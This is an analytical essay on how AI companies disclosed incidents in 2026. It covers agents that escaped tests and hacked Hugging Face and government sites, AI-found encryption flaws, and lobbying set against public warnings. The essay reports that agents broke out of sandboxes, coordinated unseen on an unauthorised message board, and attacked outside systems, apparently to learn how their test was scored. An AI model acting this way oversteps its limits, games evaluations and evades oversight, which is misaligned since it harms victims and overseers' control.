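A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maintainer. The maintainer confirms the flaw and releases an update that fixes it. Then the researcher publishes the details, so that users understand why they need the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Researchers usually set a deadline, because a maintainer who doesn't expect the flaw to be made public may never fix it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. It allows much less if attackers are already using the flaw, since by then secrecy mainly hurts the people under attack.

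Waiting for a repair before telling the public works well for a bug in a web browser, because one company can fix it and most users will update within weeks. A general danger from AI, such as loss of human control, has no such repair, so a company that waited for one would wait indefinitely.

The cases of late 2026 fall in between. When a company's agents break into another organisation's computers, the victim needs to check its systems and change its passwords, but can't start until it knows about the break-in. The company that owes it a warning is also responsible for the attack, whereas a researcher usually reports someone else's mistake. With encryption, a fix already exists, but a huge number of organisations have to install it, and many had planned to take years to do so.

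### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, the models coordinated their escape from a secure test environment without their developers noticing. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face about an attack it had not detected, whatever its disclosure policy was.

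OpenAI disclosed later in July that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August, after its own investigation, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score the test. The two accounts are compatible, because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. But someone who heard only about "two models" would probably imagine a much smaller event.

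Several competitors made similar disclosures in the following days and weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Anthropic and Meta, whose systems had broken out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. The companies may have found these cases only because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look, or they may have already known about them and found it easier to disclose them once OpenAI had admitted something worse.

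On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Census Bureau data and two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in unexpected ways. The company said the agents had read only public information and that it had found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC systems. A spokesperson said OpenAI was notifying organisations whenever its review found a possible effect on their systems.

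Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, added a more serious case the same day. It had found that agents apparently from OpenAI tried a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of damage. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government websites in five states, though it couldn't trace all of it to OpenAI.

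Some of Transluce's evidence came from the open web. Agents that visit other people's websites can leave traces for outsiders to find, so a company that doesn't disclose what its agents did risks having someone else report it. That risk is a better check on a company's honesty than officials had in most of the private briefings described earlier.

The dates below come from the companies' statements and from news reports. A cell is blank where these accounts give no date.

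| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Affected party heard | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | | | | July 2026 |
| Anthropic system escapes a test environment | | | | | By 9 September 2026 |
| Meta system escapes a test environment | | | | | By 9 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents use SEC and Census Bureau data | | | | | 25 September 2026 |
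| Agents apparently from OpenAI try to hack an Education Department site | | | By 25 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 25 September 2026, from Transluce |
| Anthropic model in testing uses government and other systems | | | | By October 2026 | By October 2026 |
| AI models find weaknesses in encryption | "Recent months" before December 2026 | | | Before 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 from US agencies, 5 December from the companies |

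Only the last column is full. Without knowing when OpenAI detected the attack and when it told Hugging Face, nobody outside the two companies can say whether the notice took an hour or a week. The delay matters to a victim because a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. Publishing these dates would not help an attacker, so the usual reason for secrecy doesn't apply. A company's lawyers may still prefer to leave them out, since proof of a long delay would help anyone who sued. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents don't solve this, because they generally require a report to an authority, not the public.

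### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", and in September Altman said it was "still the most severe event we've seen".

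The dispute is therefore partly about what OpenAI should have expected. OpenAI will find it harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable because Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for tests of whether a model could escape.

California's claim is about how OpenAI contained its agents, not how quickly it reported them, so a win for the state would not directly punish disclosure. But OpenAI's admission that its models were responsible presumably made the case easier to bring, and another company might now hesitate to make a similar admission.

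### A week of rumours about encryption

Word of the encryption findings got out before any official announcement. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that 21 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and then had to explain that it was independent of the company and that his post was not a hint. The day before, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had assured customers that it knew of no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

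On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. The same day, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, and had said that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (quoted in int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*).

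The lattice attack turned out to be unrelated to the secret findings. Because Anthropic had published it, outside cryptographers were able to examine it, and they soon judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Outsiders could not assess the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI had given to the government. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, though, since the lattice work was safe to publish because it was harmless.

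### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of National Security Systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. It wrote that these discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

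The same day, in another statement, the NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, publicly backed the advice to switch.

Both statements can be true, although they sound contradictory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that the attack might be barely practical, because it would be slow and few organisations could afford to run it. Such an attack could be an immediate threat to a defence ministry without being a widespread one. The statements also had different audiences. The first was for people who guard state secrets, while Valsorda thought the second was meant to reassure the general public.

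People disagree about how worried to be because nobody has published how much work the attack takes. Many websites use P-256, an elliptic-curve encryption standard. The best publicly known attack on it needs about 2^128 steps, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. At the same speed, a new method that needed 2^100 steps would still take about 40,000 years, but one that needed 2^80 would take two weeks.

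Cryptographers would call P-256 broken in both of the last two cases. Schneier (2026) explained in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that they use the word for any algorithm that is weaker than expected, even if no working system is exposed. He then relayed a claim from a "reliable source" that P-256 was broken, and readers who didn't have that definition in mind could easily have taken this for a catastrophe.

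Even an attack that works only years from now can harm people today. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they could break the encryption. If a hospital sends records over a weakly encrypted connection this week and someone stores a copy, better encryption next year will not protect that copy. This differs from a browser bug because every week that people don't know they should switch adds to what an attacker might eventually read.

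### What officials withheld and what their advice gave away

Neither the agencies nor the companies named the weak algorithms. But the NSA had to tell operators which types of encryption to check their systems for, and the list in its advisory included elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded within hours that curves the size of P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

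Others were less sure. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, an older encryption method, so the same choices would have appeared with or without a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, cited by int08h, noted that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago. The timing also had an ordinary explanation, since operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's standards, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

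Valsorda's better evidence was that the NSA now allowed a widely available form of hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, and an agency following its normal timetable would have had little reason to change that. The change is good evidence that the NSA was in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the algorithm.

The episode shows how difficult it is to keep a flaw secret while telling people to repair it. Naming the systems to fix also shows attackers where to look, but without that information a bank with thousands of systems has to guess which to replace first. The NSA gave experts enough information to draw an alarming conclusion but not enough to confirm it.

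The practical instructions were at least fairly consistent:

- The NSA told operators to list the encryption each system uses and move to the post-quantum standards. Where that isn't yet possible for the certificates at the root of a system's security, they can use P-384 or RSA with long keys as a stopgap.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, told organisations on 3 December to start with high-risk and critical systems. It promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods.
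- Valsorda's advice to everyone else was to make sure that they could update their software.

### The market reaction and the British confirmation

Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* on 3 December that Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low. The fall wasn't necessarily panic, because Bitcoin owners authorise payments with an elliptic curve of the same size as P-256, and a weakness in such curves could eventually let a thief sign for someone else's coins. Caputo and colleagues reported that shares in cybersecurity companies soared in the same week.

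People who had received private briefings also gave the public different impressions. Matthew Prince, who runs the web traffic and security company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Prince may have been advising caution rather than describing the findings, but readers had no way to tell. Cloudflare also stands to gain if customers hurry to upgrade their security.

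The best outside support for the companies came from Britain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received a briefing from the NSA. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," Whitehouse told the Financial Times, adding that it posed no immediate threat. His statement carries more weight than an official's agreement that AI is dangerous, because an expert can check a mathematical attack by working through it but can't check a forecast about superintelligence that way. But Whitehouse didn't say whether British experts had checked the attack themselves, and the centre belongs to an intelligence agency that works closely with the NSA.

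### The joint statement of 5 December

In a statement on 5 December, which the White House circulated, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their involvement. They said the flaws "have always existed" and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

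The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The agencies had ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. The companies' wording sounds more reassuring, but it could be true even if an expensive attack endangered a foreign ministry or a bank's central systems. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had said whether the flaws only weakened the affected encryption or broke it completely.

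The companies' actions were more informative. They moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Moving that quickly is expensive and risks outages, so they evidently don't think the danger is decades off. Their schedule may not be a good guide for everyone else, though, because foreign governments have much more reason to spend heavily on stealing the companies' models than on reading a small business's email.

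### Was this the right way to handle it?

The case for withholding the details is fairly strong. A published method would have let attackers start at once, while most organisations will need months or years to replace their encryption. A fix was already available, so people could start applying it without knowing exactly what was wrong. Hurst disagreed with Valsorda about what the advisory implied, but thought people could know what to do without settling that question. Schneier thought the panicked statements were unjustified, but he believed the problem was real because the NSA doesn't make such announcements lightly.

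Secrecy may not delay other developers for long, however. They now know that AI can find weaknesses in this mathematics, and they have a reasonable idea where to look. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier expected OpenAI's reported halt to cryptographic research to help for only a few months, until open-source models caught up.

The greatest harm may come from a rushed repair, because replacing encryption in a hurry can take important systems down. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) compares the likely result to the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Soghoian blames the lack of reliable information and singles out NIST, whose only statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. By 5 December, Cook (*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, 2026) was trying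 to work out how strong elliptic curves would be if the rumours were true.

Knowledge was also spread very unevenly. Cloudflare and the British government received briefings, while most banks and hospitals had to rely on blog posts. Anyone who knew early could have sold bitcoin before the price fell. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak. This secrecy prevents the people best able to correct a false rumour from doing so.

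Outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the dates of discovery are secret. The companies may fear that the dates would show which model found the weaknesses or how quickly it found them.

Some of these drawbacks look avoidable. The companies could have posted a hash on the day of each encryption discovery, like the ones Anthropic published for Mythos Preview's bug reports. This would have revealed nothing about the flaw, and would eventually have let anyone compare that day with the date of the report to the government. The companies could also have shown the attack to several independent cryptographers and let them publish their judgment of its severity. Soghoian similarly wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group might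 be able to provide the independent review, although Otto found that it had not explained how it chooses cases or publishes its findings.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure also ends with publication, but neither company has given a date for it. Some delay is reasonable while so many systems remain exposed. Without a deadline, though, slow organisations have one less reason to hurry, and outsiders may never be able to test the claim that the public faced no immediate threat.

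### The agency that heard first

Whoever is warned first about a flaw usually wants it repaired. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so a weakness in encryption is useful to it for as long as its targets don't know. Soghoian asks whether the agency had already found these flaws itself, and accepts that only people with access to classified information could say. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, but this is only weak evidence that the NSA hadn't already made it, because an agency that had known for years might not have told even a close ally.

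The 2 December warning shows that the NSA didn't simply keep the flaws for its own use. We don't know how long it waited, because the date of the companies' reports is missing too. If it had the reports for a week, it probably spent that time checking them and preparing advice. A delay of several months would be harder to defend.

The NSA was then considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian, citing Reuters, adds that the agency had already shut down this research at the companies and had proposed security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at anything they found. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing claims that it had asked for a pause. The NSA could deny slowing AI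 in general and still have made a narrower request about code-breaking.

Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that industry leaders and independent experts argue such controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, and OpenAI had reportedly just told its own researchers to stop. OpenAI could defend controlled safety tests while banning freelance code-breaking by its staff without contradicting itself, but the joint statement didn't mention the ban.

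In the 1980s, int08h recalls, the NSA tried to control cryptographic research by seeking a committee to review academic papers before publication. The "first look" rule would apply the same idea to AI companies, and could make private warnings less likely. A company that loses control of its research after reporting a flaw has a reason to report the next one later, or to stop looking for flaws that a foreign developer may find anyway.

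## Do companies say the same thing in private? Text counts, lobbying records and insiders

AI companies may express more or less fear in private than they do in public. Most briefings stay secret, so outsiders compare public statements with lobbying papers, spending reports and insiders' accounts. Some companies have quietly sought lighter rules than their leaders' speeches suggested, yet several insiders say their colleagues are more afraid than executives admit to the press. A company whose staff fear the technology may still oppose a rule that would slow it down more than its rivals.

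### Counting the word "risk"

In June 2026, after the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the Financial Times measured how often Anthropic and OpenAI had talked about danger that year. The newspaper counted terms related to risk, regulation and safety in official statements, social media posts and published articles, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site. Anthropic and Amodei used 5 of these terms per 1,000 words, while OpenAI and Altman used 0.6. Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and OpenAI used it 30 times.

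A rate like this also depends on what else a company publishes. It falls when the company puts out more product announcements, even if its warnings become more alarming.

The companies differed in what they emphasised as well as in how often they raised the subject. OpenAI used "safeguard", which usually appears in sentences meant to reassure, 33 times, slightly more often than "risk". Anthropic used "risk" nearly three times as often as "safeguard". Anthropic also used "vulnerability" 128 times, compared with OpenAI's 10, but it had spent the spring describing software flaws that Mythos had found, and the word is a technical term in that setting.

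One long essay can also change the result. Anthropic used "risk", "safeguard" and "vulnerability" 585 times in total, so at 5 terms per 1,000 words, the collection would contain at least 117,000 words. Amodei's 20,000-word January essay could make up as much as a sixth of that if the newspaper included it.

Altman attributes Anthropic's habit to marketing. In a podcast interview in April, he mocked the announcement of Mythos by comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them. The word counts fit this charge, but they would look the same if Anthropic were sincere. Altman was also talking about a competitor's product, and by September he was endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown.

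A more basic limitation is that the newspaper compared one company's public statements with another's, so its word counts can't show whether companies say the same thing in private. Nobody has done the same count for briefing papers or emails to officials. Someone would still have to read those documents, because "we have removed the risk" and "we cannot control the risk" each add one to the total. OpenAI's low rate could mean that its leaders worried less, worried but kept quiet, or preferred other words.

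### What leaders say and what their companies support

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies' statements on extreme risk and positions on safety laws, up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected them and seven outside experts graded them. The institute campaigns on AI risk and some of the experts are well known for their own warnings, so another panel might have graded less harshly. Readers can check the quotations and legislative positions themselves.

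| Company | Public statements on extreme risk | Positions on safety laws | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25% | Endorsed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Altman's tone softened between 2015 and 2025 | Opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis warns often; Google's chief executive rarely does | Opposed SB 1047; industry groups representing Google opposed SB 53 and SB 315 | B− |
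| Meta | Little until new leaders arrived in 2025, more since | Opposed SB 1047; a trade group it belongs to opposed SB 315 | D+ |
| xAI | Musk warns; the company doesn't | Musk supported SB 1047; the company took no position on later bills | D |
| Mistral | Its chief executive calls such warnings "distraction tactics" | Signed the EU code of practice | D− |

The other three companies are Chinese. Two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, say little about extreme risk. But the chief executive of the third, Z.ai, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

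The experts found the sharpest contrast between words and conduct at Google DeepMind. Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy and wants the world to take its dangers as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the 2025 Paris summit, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Hassabis may believe his own warnings and still have little control over Google's lobbyists, so an official who hears him should not assume that Google will support a law based on what he says.

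Altman did change his own message. In 2015 he said AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", and ten years later he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute judged that he had tempered his warnings. But he later proposed an international body with the power to slow development, a few days after the institute stopped collecting evidence for its 2026 edition.

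Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026, but in February Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy and dropped its binding promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The company now makes recommendations for the whole industry without committing to follow them alone. Amodei could argue that a lone pause would only help less careful rivals. Dropping the promise still weakens his warnings as evidence, because it was one of the few ways Anthropic could show it would sacrifice something to act on them.

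The institute also asked companies whether they had promised to tell governments about serious dangers. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, and Anthropic has procedures for meeting legal deadlines. Even so, OpenAI has briefed officials repeatedly and reported the encryption weaknesses, but officials can't count on this continuing because the company is free to stop.

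Companies also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so, but it did not say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Companies may therefore know about one another's dangers before any government does.

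The institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53 in its evidence table, but says in its summary of the experts' comments that OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom urging California to align its rules with federal and international ones rather than add its own. A reader could interpret that as opposition or as a request for changes. Lobbying letters are often ambiguous in this way, and the ambiguity can benefit the company.

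### What OpenAI told Brussels

The clearest documents come from Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission during the drafting of the EU's AI Act. Early drafts would have put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight.

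Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that the employees said they were aware of the risks and doing all they could about them, but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

OpenAI answered that September in a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It called its approach to reducing risk "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that this was enough. It also wanted to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought labelling rules would be sufficient.

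The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left the amendment out and gave powerful general-purpose models a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." But Google and Microsoft had been asking for similar things, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference by itself.

Perrigo published the paper a month after Altman had asked the US Senate for federal licensing, while Altman was touring the world calling for global regulation. The paper does contrast with those public statements, but less than its publication date suggests, because OpenAI wrote it two months before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. By May 2023 Altman was also criticising the European law openly. He said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then withdrew the remark.

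The two positions were also about different dangers, so one person could hold both. Altman wanted licences for systems above a certain level of capability, while much of the Brussels paper dealt with ordinary uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made a criticism that is harder to answer. He said OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures and asked for regulation, but said no when they proposed making those measures the legal minimum. A company that already meets a standard loses little if the law requires it, unless the company expects to lower its standard later or thinks officials will apply the law badly. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

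### California's SB 1047 and later state bills

The 2024 fight over SB 1047 tested companies' general support for regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. A year earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits. OpenAI might reply that it wanted federal rules rather than state ones, which has been its usual position since. But Congress had passed none, so opposing the state bill meant going without any rules for the time being.

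Anthropic first objected to the bill and helped to reshape it. Among other changes, it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By 2026, however, Anthropic wanted the federal government to be able to stop a dangerous release. This change of position over two years was open, since Anthropic's letters on the bill became public during the debate. Google and Meta opposed the bill, which in Meta's case matched its public scepticism about extreme risk.

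The pattern continued in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. Both companies truthfully told the public that they supported regulation, but a legislator who heard only that would have missed their main disagreement.

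Both companies warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that once anyone can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards. This is true, and he says the same in public. But stricter rules for open models would also benefit companies that mostly sell closed ones, by burdening their competitors. An official can accept the technical point and still ask other experts how strict the rules should be.

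### Where the money went

Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on US federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, notes that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia between April and June.

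Spending rose again in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company.

American lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which issues and bills it raised, but not what its lobbyists said. Digi.no describes the leading companies as trying to limit regulation, but Anthropic's reported spending of $3.53 million doesn't show whether its lobbyists asked for looser or stricter rules.

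Campaign money is easier to interpret because political groups usually announce what they want. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million before the midterm elections. That is over 30 times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, though the donors include investors who work for neither company.

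OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found one of the largest groups, Leading the Future. The Future of Life Institute reports that Leading the Future has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and legal liability. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI guardrails.

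Anthropic's donation is consistent with its speeches, but Brockman's is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI wants compulsory federal evaluations, and Brockman joined Altman's November call for proven safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such political groups, and Leading the Future also supports candidates who, like OpenAI, want a single national framework. Brockman may have changed his mind, but a candidate who received the group's money would reasonably conclude that OpenAI's leaders don't want mandatory testing.

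### How companies influence regulators

Lobbying is only one way companies can shape what officials believe. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture its regulators in the United States. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned the prestige of industry figures, and seven mentioned the media.

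The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. David Sacks later warned of the opposite, strict rules that would shut out small firms. The interviews predate the events of 2026 and record what 17 people believed was happening, not how often it happened.

For a much larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They discarded mass mailings and very short attachments, which left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses. They used language models to find every source the commenters cited, and checked samples by hand.

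Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than other people's, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with it. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

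Businesses were no more likely than most others to cite their own research. But when they did, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and AI researchers of all kinds publish early drafts, so it is weak evidence of anything improper.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal case to their associations. Similarly, Google's leaders could talk about the dangers of AI while industry groups opposed safety bills. Any comparison of a company's public and private positions should therefore include the associations it pays.

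Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information. They counted citations in public documents, so their results don't rule out capture by other routes. A company with striking test results may prefer to present them in a closed meeting, where no critic will see them. Many businesses in the study also only use AI, so the average may not describe Anthropic or OpenAI.

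### What insiders say about private fears

None of these documents shows how worried company leaders are when they talk among themselves. The most direct claim about that comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he hears the same people express fear privately. He also insists that the warnings are not a marketing stunt. If he is right, companies play down the danger in public, contrary to the usual suspicion that they exaggerate it.

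Coxon had little to gain from promoting Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. With Anthropic hoping for a valuation near $2 trillion, leaving then could have cost him a lot of money, which would suggest that he meant what he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, but he attacked OpenAI as well.

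Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both presumably had shares in the company, which was weeks away from publishing its plans for a stock market listing. They could have offended their employer, though a sceptic might answer that talk of world-changing power had never lowered the company's valuation.

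Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people inside Anthropic are afraid, but neither said that executives tone this down for the press. That part of the claim comes from Coxon alone, who named no executive and gave no example. The claim clearly doesn't apply to everything Amodei says, since he has publicly put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%.

The claim also doesn't seem to apply equally to both companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Coxon as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." If so, OpenAI's calmer public statements might honestly reflect calmer staff. Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his complaint was about what the race would lead to.

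Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is less unusual than it sounds. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Most of them had no frontier model to sell or investors to impress, so their answers suggest that such fears don't have to come from company marketing.

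Axios provides some support from unnamed sources. In September, its reporters said that the dozens of people they had talked to inside the companies over several months sounded increasingly "spooked". In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

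OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither company denied the story, but neither said how bad the test results were. It's also unclear from the story how many employees "many" means. People who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to call a reporter or announce a resignation, so the insiders we hear from are probably more worried than the average employee.

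### Who is allowed to speak

Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions, because they can compare internal evidence with what a company publishes. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

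This is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous. But competitors would also value this information, so a company that cared only about profit would redact it too. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have very little means of checking it, as with the encryption findings. Government officials with access to the full version could check more.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is stronger evidence of a gap than anything Coxon said, because METR had seen internal data and could compare it with the published account. METR's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic understated the acceleration deliberately. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

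Employees who talk to evaluators may be taking a risk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

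Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

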